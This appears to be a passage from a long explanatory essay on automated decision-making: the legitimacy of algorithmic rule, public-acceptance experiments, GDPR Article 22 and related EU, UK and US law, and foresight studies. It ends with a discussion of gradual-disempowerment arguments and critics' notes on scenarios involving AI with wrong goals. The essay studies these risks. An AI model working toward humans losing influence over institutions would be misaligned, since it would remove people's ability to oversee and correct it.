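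Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free space, so a book may sit beside a saucepan. This is efficient, but workers can't find anything without directions from the software. That may not matter much in a warehouse, but in a tax office citizens would know that the software looked for likely tax evaders without knowing why it flagged them. Danaher thinks that someone facing the power of the state is entitled to know more than the software's general purpose.

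He doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms. He thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, and better tax collection pays for public services. An algorithm may also be less prejudiced than an official in choosing whom to audit. Rejecting it could therefore make the government less legitimate in other ways.

Danaher considers several ways to keep the benefits of algorithmic decisions while preserving public understanding of them, and doubts that any is enough. Most people would have to rely on experts to review an algorithm, which brings back rule by experts. Drugs or implants that modestly improved human thinking wouldn't let anyone follow billions of data points. Citizens could record officials' behaviour, but the recordings wouldn't show how the software reached its decisions. Citizens could also use their own AI assistants, which is more practical now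 than when Danaher wrote, since a claimant can ask a language model to explain an agency's rules. But she then has to trust the assistant and the company behind it.

The second step of his argument can be challenged, because some algorithms, such as published points rules, are easy to understand. Furendal suggests that such algorithms may be enough for routine, low-stakes decisions, but that decisions involving value judgements may need public debate and can't be left entirely to machine learning without losing democratic legitimacy. Ivanov makes a similar distinction, though mainly for practical reasons.

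*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* challenges the first step. It argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to a breach of people's rights or of duties owed to them. Since algorithms don't seem to have such duties, standards designed for human rulers may not apply to them. The claim about opacity is plausible, but algorithms' lack of duties matters less in practice because organisations still choose and run them. An agency that owes a claimant reasons for a decision still owes them when it uses an algorithm to decide.

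### What people accept

In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich report an online experiment on the EU's annual budget, run with 572 people in April 2019. Everyone read about 250 words on the budget and saw the same pie chart of how the EU would spend the money. One group read that politicians had decided, another that an AI system would decide alone, and a third that the AI would propose a budget for politicians to pass. Participants then rated several statements from 1 to 5. The table shows roughly how many points higher or lower the two AI arrangements scored than politicians alone.

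| What people rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---:|---:|
| Citizens can take part and have influence | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| The process is fair and appropriate | −0.35 | No significant difference |
| The budget will achieve its goals | −0.22 | No significant difference |
| I accept the decision | −0.35 | No significant difference |

People rated the same budget lower when they thought a machine had decided it alone. The researchers had expected people to have more faith in the AI's results than in the politicians', but they had less. Letting politicians make the final decision removed most of the difference, although people still felt that citizens had less influence than when politicians decided alone.

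The differences were modest, and even under the existing system, where politicians decide alone, participants rated citizens' influence at only 1.90 out of 5. Starke and Lünich conclude that people tend to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate, but participants' average rating for whether the AI's budget would achieve its goals was 3.15, slightly above the midpoint. The participants were volunteers from a German panel that didn't represent the population, and nearly 60% had a degree or similar qualification. The experiment predates most people's first use of a language model, so opinions may have changed.

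Human review may reassure people without improving decisions. The participants responded to a sentence saying that politicians would have the last word. They weren't told whether the politicians would study the proposal or simply sign it.

Acceptance also depends on the decision and on how the deployer makes it. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) studied this with vignettes, short invented cases, changing one detail at a time to see whether the type of public decision, its safeguards, the data it used and the errors it made mattered. Similar surveys about companies' decisions suggest that people find automation less legitimate when the decision is important, and that common measures such as notices and impact statements do little to reassure them. When the outcome was bad, only especially strong safeguards helped. Neither safeguards nor good outcomes made up for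 using a factor such as race.

General reassurance also seems to achieve little. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 experiment in Belgium in which information about ethical AI hardly changed people's trust or their support for a policy. Their existing views on privacy, government and AI were better predictors. Explaining the reasons for a decision may work better. Engel cites 2026 research by Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach, who found that giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer and could help close the gap between human and AI decision-makers.

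Someone might trust a government to decide quickly and well but still feel that citizens no longer have a say. A single question about approval can miss that feeling, so *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,201 people in the UK, measured trust in government separately from the feeling of losing control over important decisions.

People may value having a say partly because it gets them what they want. In an earlier experiment by Engel and two colleagues, participants earned money, owed a 30% tax on it and could pay for influence over which charity received the tax. The more influence they had, the more honestly they paid. But most correctly expected other participants to choose charities that they themselves liked, so the researchers concluded that people wanted influence mainly to get a good outcome.

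A stricter test is whether people accept a decision that goes against them. Democracies depend on this because every election has losers. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 people. An AI interviewer had collected personal experiences related to policy questions, and an interactive display showed them alongside predicted support for each policy. People who used the display saw the process as more legitimate, trusted it more and understood others better, even though every participant faced decisions they had opposed.

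The display could help people live with honest disagreement. But it raised acceptance without changing any of the decisions, so a government could use a similar tool to make people accept a bad decision as easily as a good one.

### Why acceptance matters and when it misleads

Governments depend on people obeying most rules without anyone checking. According to Engel, research finds that the most important influence on compliance is how people feel officials or courts have treated them or someone close to them. A tax office whose software seems arbitrary may therefore lose more in voluntary payments than it gains from better audits.

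Companies need acceptance too, because people who reject their power can complain, sue or go elsewhere. When Apple made it harder for Facebook to track iPhone users, Facebook protested and lost revenue, but the public supported the change. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* suggests that people had already stopped seeing Facebook's business model as legitimate. Campaigners can also use public disapproval to influence companies that don't care about the moral argument, as anti-sweatshop campaigners did with Nike.

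But people can be wrong about who deserves their trust. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. They think such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because software seems objective and companies often keep its workings secret. People also become less willing to question something they use every day, so a system can gain acceptance just by staying in use.

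Deployers can also influence public opinion directly. Engel notes that managing perceptions is an old task of government, and that AI makes it possible to tailor the message to each person. An agency that measures its legitimacy only by its approval rating may find it cheaper to improve its advertising than to improve the system.

An average can also hide the views that matter most, those of the people subject to the decisions. Suppose 2% of adults receive a benefit and all of them object to the software that checks their claims, while 80% of other adults approve of it. A national survey would find 78.4% approval (0.98 × 0.80). A deployer should therefore survey decision subjects separately and find out why they object.

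The same arithmetic is a problem for democratic authorisation. The claimants are only 2% of voters, so a referendum on the software would pass easily even if they had a fair and equal say in it. Their protection has to come from limits on what a majority may authorise, such as basic rights that no reasonable person would reject, and from courts that will enforce those limits.

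## What does the law allow?

Courts can protect a minority from the majority's software only if they have a law to enforce. Laws on automated decisions differ in which decisions they cover, how much human involvement exempts a decision, and what they provide to the person affected.

European laws have limited automated decision-making for decades. A French law of 1978 barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). An EU directive of 1995 made this protection a general right, and the GDPR kept it in Article 22, which has applied since May 2018.

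### Which decisions does Article 22 cover?

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. A legal effect changes someone's rights or contracts, as when an agency refuses them a benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. The rule does not cover most online advertising.

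This test differs from Ivanov's, which would leave people out of quick, standardised decisions where a mistake does little harm. Article 22 still covers a credit refusal that is quick and standardised, even if the sum at stake is small, as with the €10-a-month phone contract in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A lender whose software never made a mistake would still need a legal ground for letting it decide alone.

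Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a deployer might try to avoid it by having an employee approve every result. But the 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful rather than token. A decision therefore still falls under Article 22 if the employee approves every score without examining it. This gives people some of the protection that Wagner wanted for quasi-automated decisions. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies when reviewers do more than rubber-stamp but less than decide for themselves, as many do.

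### When is a score a decision?

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A credit bureau could then argue that it only supplied a number, and the bank could argue that its own employee made the decision, which would leave nobody responsible for an automated decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to credit bureaus as well as lenders. This is similar to the broad definition of automated decision-making, which includes outputs that largely settle a matter.

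Suppose a bureau sells the same score to three lenders. The first refuses everyone who scores below 40. The second has an officer look at each file, but she nearly always follows the score. The third treats the score as one of ten facts and often lends to people with low scores. The score is very probably a decision for the first lender's customers, probably one for the second's, and probably not one for the third's. The bureau's legal position therefore depends on what its clients do with the score, which it may not know.

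It is also unclear how to measure whether a lender draws strongly on a score. Counting how often the lender's decisions agree with the score isn't enough, because a good judge of credit would often reach the same decisions without it. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge's decisions usually matched the tool's recommendation even when the judge hadn't seen it. A lender could run a similar test by hiding the score from its officers in a random sample of cases. If they refused 30% of low scorers without seeing the score and 95% after seeing it, most of the refusals in the second group would clearly be due to the score.

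Flags that only start an investigation are harder still. In Amsterdam, a high score only prompted an investigation, so the city could have argued that a person made every decision that mattered. A Dutch parent whose childcare allowance stopped while officials reviewed her claim could have argued more convincingly that the flag significantly affected her.

### The Uber fine

Breaking Article 22 can lead to a large fine. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published a summary of a Dutch decision to fine Uber €824,990,000. According to the summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when drivers' customer ratings were too low. If the low ratings persisted, it closed the account permanently. Drivers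 lost their income from Uber while they were locked out.

The case began when a human rights organisation took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. The Dutch regulator handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers and hadn't told them enough about this. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

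The regulator's findings covered temporary suspensions as well as permanent ones. A company can't assume that a reversible decision is insignificant, since a driver may need this week's income to pay the rent. Suspending an account immediately may be reasonable when a passenger could be in danger, but low ratings are seldom so urgent that a person can't read them first.

The case also shows that the protection can be slow. The events took place between 2018 and 2022, so some drivers had waited about eight years by the time the EDPB published its summary. A fine also doesn't by itself compensate drivers for lost income.

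### What the exceptions allow

Under Article 22, a deployer may let software decide alone only when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. The deployer may use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, in an automated decision only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

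The contract exception depends heavily on the meaning of "necessary". On a strict reading, the exception is almost useless, because a loan officer could decide on a loan and the bank hardly ever needs software to do it. The exception covers most of what banks do if automation counts as necessary whenever a bank chooses to handle applications that way. A court could take a position in between, for example by asking whether the bank could handle the number of applications it receives in any other way.

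The exception for decisions authorised by law resembles the democratic authorisation that Stone and Mittelstadt favour, while explicit consent has the weaknesses they find in consent in general.

A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She also has a right to know that the decision was automated and, under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, to have it explained.

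Regulators read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, though it could also be read as a right that people have to invoke. Suppose an employer has no exception to rely on, its software rejects 10,000 applicants, and 1% of them would object. A prohibition protects all 10,000, while a right would protect only the 100 who object. The Dutch regulator treated Article 22 as a prohibition when it found that Uber had violated it.

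### Will the EU relax the rule?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data and AI. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions and make such decisions easier.

The dispute is partly about wording, since "forbidden unless one of three conditions is met" and "allowed only if one of three conditions is met" cover the same decisions. But the first wording makes it clearer that the deployer has to prove its case, and it supports the regulators' view that the rule applies even if nobody complains. If a lender can't show that its software is necessary for the contract, a court that starts from a ban will probably rule against it, while one that starts from a permission might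 give it the benefit of the doubt.

The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted the change. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council compromise that appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, as Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also reports. In June, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the country then chairing the talks, listed the ways the compromise would simplify the GDPR, none of which concerned Article 22.

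However, the May draft kept one of the Commission's ideas in a recital, a passage that explains a law but isn't one of its binding articles. It states that a deployer may let software decide alone even if a human could have made the decision. This would rule out the strict reading of "necessary" and make the contract exception much easier to use. The draft adds that a deployer with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive. Because this compares only automated methods, it wouldn't require a bank to choose a loan officer over software.

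The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The drafts are months older, so they show the direction of the talks but don't settle what the agreed text does to Article 22. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, explains that talks can begin only once the European Parliament has adopted its own position, and members have already proposed more than 1,000 amendments. The Parliament expects to decide in February 2027, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*. The Council's position isn't law, and the existing Article 22 applies in full until the two sides agree.

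Other parts of the package could affect automated decisions even if Article 22 stays the same. Most people discover that software decided about them by asking a company for their data. Cornelißen reports that the Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse requests that are unfounded or excessive. Under the May draft, a request was abusive if the sender meant to interfere with a court case or offered to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. A rejected job applicant might ask for her data because she is considering a discrimination claim. A company could try to call this abuse, although gathering evidence is very different from interfering with a court case. In June the chair of the talks argued against letting companies refuse whenever they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was abusive.

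The Council's position would also let companies use personal data to develop or run AI without asking for consent, on the ground of "legitimate interest". That ground covers processing data, but it isn't one of the three exceptions in Article 22. An employer could therefore be allowed to run CVs through a model but not to let the model reject applicants.

### The AI Act's postponed rules

The AI Act, a separate EU law, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk category includes stand-alone systems used in recruitment, in judging creditworthiness and in access to essential services. The category depends on what a system is for, so recruitment software would probably remain in it even if a person confirmed each result.

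The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus moved faster than the part on data, and governments gave it final approval in June, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus*, the rules now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

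The same agreement weakened a duty on staff training. Companies that develop or deploy AI must still help their employees understand it but no longer have to guarantee a particular level of competence. The weaker duty may make poor review more likely, since training changed how the Pakistani judges used their AI assistant.

The postponement leaves Article 22 in force, so a bank that waits until late 2027 to examine its lending software could already be breaking that article.

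### The United Kingdom starts from permission

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These have applied since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, except where sensitive data is involved.

| | EU | UK |
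|---|---|---|
| Which decisions are covered? | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Significant automated ones |
| May software decide alone? | Only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | Yes, with safeguards, but sensitive data remains restricted |
| What takes a decision outside the rule? | Meaningful human involvement | Meaningful human involvement |
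| What does the person receive? | An explanation and, under the contract and consent exceptions, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | The safeguards that the new articles require |

The UK approach is simpler for deployers, who no longer have to argue about whether automation is necessary. It also relies more on people using their rights. If a British employer's software rejected 900 applicants and they challenged the decisions at the rate Medicare Advantage patients appealed refusals (11.7%), a person would review about 105 decisions and nobody would examine the other 795. An employer in the EU with no exception to rely on would need meaningful human involvement in all 900 cases.

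Safeguards also depend on the deployer knowing that it must provide them. An employer that mistakes its automated decisions for decision support is unlikely to offer safeguards under either system, and many of the employers the ICO talked to probably made this mistake.

### The United States and Australia

California and Colorado are also adding rules. California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in July 2025, and companies must follow them from 1 January 2027, as Rijo reports. Colorado's SB 26-189 applies from the same day. Another Californian law, SB 947, covers dismissal and discipline at work and takes effect on 1 July 2027.

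In Australia, a duty to disclose automated decisions begins on 10 December 2026. Disclosure helps people challenge a decision but doesn't by itself limit what software may decide, and it would not have made Robodebt lawful.

### A recruiter who clicks "confirm"

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job at a company in the EU. Software rejects 900 of them, and a recruiter has to confirm the rejections before the emails go out. How Article 22 of the GDPR applies probably depends on what the recruiter does before confirming them.

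| What the recruiter does | Time needed | Likely status of the rejections |
|---|---:|---|
| Confirms all 900 with one click | Seconds | Automated |
| Clicks on each name, at four seconds each | 1 hour | Almost certainly automated |
| Reads the 50 most doubtful files for three minutes each and confirms the rest unread | 2.5 hours | 50 probably human, 850 automated |
| Reads all 900 files for three minutes each and can change any result | 45 hours | Probably human |

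In the first two cases the click is a token review, so the company has made 900 solely automated decisions with significant effects. It would need one of the three exceptions. It might argue that automation is necessary for a contract because it can't fill a job with 1,000 applicants any other way. But the 900 people it rejects never get a contract, and the company could hire someone to read the applications, which would take 45 hours. If it relied on consent, applicants would really have to be able to refuse without losing their chance at the job. Under either exception, the company would have to let a rejected applicant put her case to a person, who would have to properly review the decision.

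A British company could let the software reject all 900 without needing an exception, provided it offered the required safeguards and the software used no sensitive data. The recruiter's click would not exempt the company from the rules in either country, though the company might believe it did.

Article 22 applies to individual decisions, so carefully reading 50 files doesn't make the other 850 rejections human decisions. A company that wants to review only the doubtful files should therefore treat the unread cases as automated and provide the safeguards for them. It could instead have a reviewer read every file, but that would take another 42.5 hours and might find few errors, so selective review may be the best use of the reviewer's time.

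Even if three minutes per file gives the recruiter enough time to decide, she may lack the information or the freedom to do so. A regulator would therefore have to look at how she works as well as how long she takes.

The law is less clear if the software only ranks the applicants. Suppose the recruiter reads from the top of the list and stops after 60 files, once she has found ten people to interview. The other 940 applicants have lost their chance because of where the software placed them, even though it rejected nobody. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the ranking could count as a decision because the recruiter draws strongly on it. The company would reply that she was free to keep reading. The first argument seems better, since an applicant in 800th place is no better off than one who is rejected automatically. If an outside supplier produced the ranking, it might also be responsible, as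 the credit bureau was in SCHUFA.

A decision falls outside Article 22 if a person was meaningfully involved, even if that person decided badly, as reviewers often do. The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision belong only to people rejected by software alone. An applicant whom a recruiter rejects after three minutes of reading therefore has neither right, though she may have just as much reason to want a second look. A legislature could give everyone the right to contest a serious decision, whether a person or a machine made it. Deployers would then have less to gain from arguing that a person was meaningfully involved.

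## What do foresight studies expect if more decisions are delegated?

Rules such as Article 22 protect people one decision at a time. They don't address what happens to an employer, a profession or a country once software makes most decisions of a certain kind. Foresight studies try to examine such effects before there are any outcomes to measure.

### Studying effects that haven't happened yet

In an expert canvassing, organisers ask many knowledgeable people the same questions and publish their answers and reasons. Each person answers once, without seeing the others' answers.

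Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi survey in the 1950s. It has several rounds, and after each one the participants see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons and may revise their own answers. Suppose five experts estimate what share of consumer loans software will decide alone by 2035, and they answer 20%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 90%. The expert who answered 90% points out that some lenders already let software decide small loans alone, and the one who answered 20% expects courts to intervene. In the second round the answers are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%. The median has risen from 40% to 50%, and the range has narrowed from 70 points to 50. The experts may have learned from one another's reasons or just drifted towards the middle, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which.

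The US-based Pew Research Center published three scenarios for 2035 by the futurist Jamais Cascio. In the first, people believe they are in control but can choose only among the options a system offers them. In the second, they know that machines make the important decisions and are content with this. In the third, a very small number of people, assisted by AI, hold the power to decide. A benefits agency could use these scenarios to test a plan to give every claimant the right to a human reviewer. In the first scenario, the right would help only if the reviewer could choose an option the software hadn't offered. In the second, few claimants would use it, and in the third, there might be too few officials left to provide it.

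Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change. In *Debiasing with foresight*, Erdmann and Kimpeler describe a three-year project for Germany's Federal Environment Agency on how digital technology may change environmental research and policy. The team defined the field, searched it, discussed the findings in workshops, checked them with further research and worked out with the agency how to use them. Besides reading the usual publications, the team looked at fringe sources and interviewed unconventional thinkers, because an organisation tends to notice only what it already monitors and to discount signals from people with little power. For example, a benefits agency that monitors how fast it processes claims could easily miss that its new recruits no longer learn how to calculate an entitlement.

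| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Expert canvassing | Which arguments informed people find convincing | How likely the outcome is, or what experts in general think |
| Delphi survey | Whether disagreement survives an exchange of reasons | Whether the experts who agree are right |
| Scenarios | Whether a plan would work in different futures | Which future will happen |
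| Horizon scanning | That a change has begun somewhere | How far it will spread |

Scenarios can mislead because a detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one. If a story requires five events in sequence, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

### The Pew and Elon canvassing

The best-known foresight study of delegated decisions is the canvassing of experts on human agency in 2035, which Pew and Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center released on 24 February 2023. Between 29 June and 8 August 2022, they asked experts whether, by 2035, AI systems would be designed to let people easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. According to Elon University, 540 people responded, of whom 56% answered no and 44% yes.

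The sample was not representative. The organisers invited more than 10,000 people, who could pass the link on to others, and Elon University warns that the results apply only to those who answered. A small difference in willingness to reply could have produced the whole majority. If 10,000 invited experts were evenly split, and 6% of the pessimists but 4.8% of the optimists replied, there would be 300 pessimistic answers and 240 optimistic ones, the same 56% to 44% split as in the survey. Most of those who gave their location were in North America, and three-quarters of those who gave their gender were men.

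The wording also makes the result hard to interpret. Respondents could answer only yes or no, so someone who expected people to control most decisions, but only with some effort, might have answered no because of the word "easily". J. Nathan Matias, who studies online communities at Cornell University, thought the more important question was which humans would be in control and whether anyone would hold them responsible for failures.

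Elon University's *Credited Responses* (2023) lists the main reasons respondents gave for their expectations. Many pessimists thought the companies and governments that run these systems have little incentive to give people control. Others expected people to keep choosing convenience, or thought the technology was becoming too complex for its users to direct. Paul Jones, an information scientist, observed that people can override a search engine's default settings but hardly ever do.

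Optimists expected regulation, better design and new social norms to correct the problems, as they believe happened with earlier technologies. Some also thought companies would protect people's control because customers would demand it. Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology policy institute, argued that a system which doesn't improve people's lives won't sell. This is plausible for a navigation app, whose users can delete it. But benefits agencies and employers buy software to make decisions about people who aren't the customers, so they can keep using a system that makes those people's lives worse, as happened with Robodebt.

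### How delegation stood by late 2026

The experts answered a few months before ChatGPT was released, so many of them had recommendation feeds, voice assistants and satellite navigation in mind. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that by May 2026, 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. But people can ask a chatbot for advice without letting it decide. Most of the British financial firms that the Bank of England surveyed had deployed AI agents, but hardly any gave them much autonomy.

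Events have partly supported both sides. Marc Rotenberg, who runs a centre on AI policy, predicted that laws would set high standards for human oversight and that authorities would shut down systems that failed to meet them. The EU passed such a law, and the Dutch regulator fined Uber, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The employers who had automated their hiring decisions without noticing fit the pessimists' view better, because people can't easily control a decision they don't know they have delegated.

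Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center returned to the subject in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026), which canvassed 386 experts. It found that 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years, and 56% thought that AI, once significantly more advanced, would influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. The 2022 figure was also 56%, but the match is a coincidence. The newer statement is much easier to agree with because it includes influence, and a route planner influences even a driver who remains free to ignore it.

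### Lost skill

Delegating decisions to machines may make sense for each organisation, yet can leave everyone worse off when many organisations do it. The simplest way this could happen is that people lose their skills, as Meyer feared medical staff would.

Some evidence suggests he was right. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so beginners who had never learned the skill can't explain the fall. But the study didn't assign AI at random, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. It also covered only a few months,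 and nobody knows whether the doctors would soon have recovered with practice.

Evidence from other kinds of work relies more on people's own impressions. In Rainie and Anderson's survey of language model users, 39% felt they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025) reports that most of the 301 experts it canvassed expected mainly negative effects on people's willingness to think deeply and on confidence in their own abilities. When the center asked the public the same questions, people were more worried than the experts about some of these capacities. These answers record worry, and people can overestimate or underestimate their own skills.

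Skills can also disappear because nobody acquires them. If students and employers expect software to take over a task, they have less reason to spend years learning or teaching it, even while people still do the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this "anticipatory disinvestment". The resulting shortage makes automation more necessary. A hospital that stops training specialists can still hire them from other hospitals, but if every hospital stops training them, there will eventually be nobody to hire.

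Relying on a machine isn't always harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes deference from disempowerment. Whether deferring to a model harms someone depends on its effects, such as whether it distorts her picture of reality or leads her to value judgements that aren't really her own. For example, a claimant who lets software calculate her entitlement loses nothing if the calculation is right and she can still tell when it isn't.

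### Dependence that makes withdrawal costly

Suppose a benefits agency has 100 caseworkers who can each decide 500 claims a year, enough for all 50,000 claims it receives. It hands the decisions to software and stops hiring caseworkers, but dismisses none. If 10% of the remaining caseworkers leave each year, 59 are left after five years and 35 after ten. These 35 could decide 17,500 claims a year, about a third of the total. If they are out of practice and work at half speed, they could decide only 8,750. The agency saves money every year by not hiring, and becomes unable to work without its software even though nobody decided that it should.

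Competition can have a similar effect on companies. In another invented example, two lenders each earn €10 million a year with human loan officers. If only one automates, it takes customers from the other and earns €12 million, while its rival earns €6 million. If both automate, they pass most of the savings on to borrowers through cheaper loans and earn €9 million each. Each lender earns more by automating, whatever its rival does, so both automate and end up earning less than before. Even if both lenders regretted losing their officers, either one would reduce its earnings to €6 million by bringing them back alone.

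### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues go much further, arguing that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because these systems can't work without people. People steer the systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive, and one that depends on soldiers and officials has to avoid giving orders they would refuse.

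If AI did most of this work, these reasons would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a state that lives off oil revenue, which needs less tax from its citizens and tends to listen to them less. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to draft, interpret and apply the laws. Damage could also spread from the economy to politics, because companies that profit from automation could use their money to gain political influence. Even a remedy such as taxing AI companies to support people could cause trouble, because the government would gain power over those who lived on the payments while their economic power over it declined.

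Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could collectively lose influence over their institutions, perhaps irreversibly, even if every system did what its deployer asked and made no mistakes. They think this could end in human extinction, and they don't believe anyone has a convincing plan to prevent it.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies the idea to governments around 2049. It argues that once machines decide quickly, human deliberation looks like a delay and an expense, and institutions will rationally get rid of it. The imaginary benefits agency that counted a wrong refusal as a €25 loss would reason the same way.

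The argument explains how harm could arise but not how likely it is. The comparison with oil states supports part of the argument, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests the outcome depends on how strong a country's institutions are before it stops needing its citizens' work.

### Critics of gradual disempowerment

According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, competition could take power from most people but probably not from everyone. People would still own companies and land after they stopped earning wages, and governments could tax whatever AI earned. The few leaders of the main states and AI companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing control. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single encounter. The notes conclude that the most convincing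 disempowerment scenarios depend either on AI with the wrong goals or on a few people gaining extreme power.

This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is less reassuring for the people subject to the decisions. A claimant who can't influence the agency's software is in much the same position whether a small elite controls it or nobody does.

According to the notes, handing over decisions may also not be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and AI that reliably served human interests might do a better job. The answer depends partly on whose interests the AI serves. Software that does exactly what an agency wants can still be used against claimants, as Robodebt was. Stone and Mittelstadt would add that making excellent decisions doesn't give the decision-maker a right to make them.

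In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises such scenarios on sociological grounds for including feedback that worsens a trend but leaving out feedback that might stop it. In his view, societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist, so a trend may branch or reverse. Fear of AI could cause serious conflict before the AI that people fear exists.

Several cases support his view, since lawyers, journalists and members of parliament eventually stopped systems that had harmed people. But Robodebt ran for about four years before it collapsed, and stopping it took people with the skill to find the fault and courts willing to listen. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a future in which institutions no longer need such people or courts.

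### Does human and organisational change set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but no faster than people and organisations can change. Even if AI designs drugs more quickly, for example, patients still have to wait for clinical trials. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the adoption of AI in safety-critical areas lags decades behind its invention. If this view is right, people have time to notice and respond to loss of skill or growing dependence.

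They don't treat slowness as good in itself. They criticise people who want to preserve existing institutions unchanged, and would ask whether trials could safely become faster. They also want society to become better able to absorb harm and recover from it, and consider this resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

The cautious use of agents in finance fits their account, but Robodebt doesn't. The Australian government rapidly expanded its reviews using a simple calculation that involved little more than division. Organisations can therefore change quickly when the technology is simple, the savings are large and the people who bear the risk can't refuse. Slow change also isn't a complete answer to Kulveit and colleagues, because their argument assumes that power shifts gradually. Whether institutions keep the ability to reverse course matters more than the speed of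 change.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the scholar David Collingridge described a problem that applies to all these forecasts. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

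The benefits agency faces this dilemma. In the first year, it could switch its software off within a week and give the work back to its 100 caseworkers, but it has no evidence that it should. By the tenth year, it may have clear evidence of harm but only 35 caseworkers to take the work back.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people can wait and deal with problems as they appear, when they will understand them better and may have better AI to help. Problems do become easier to understand over time, but this argument neglects the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that the technology also becomes harder to change. Collingridge's answer was to rely less on prediction and to prefer decisions that can be corrected if they turn out to be wrong. For automated decisions, this suggests four conditions.

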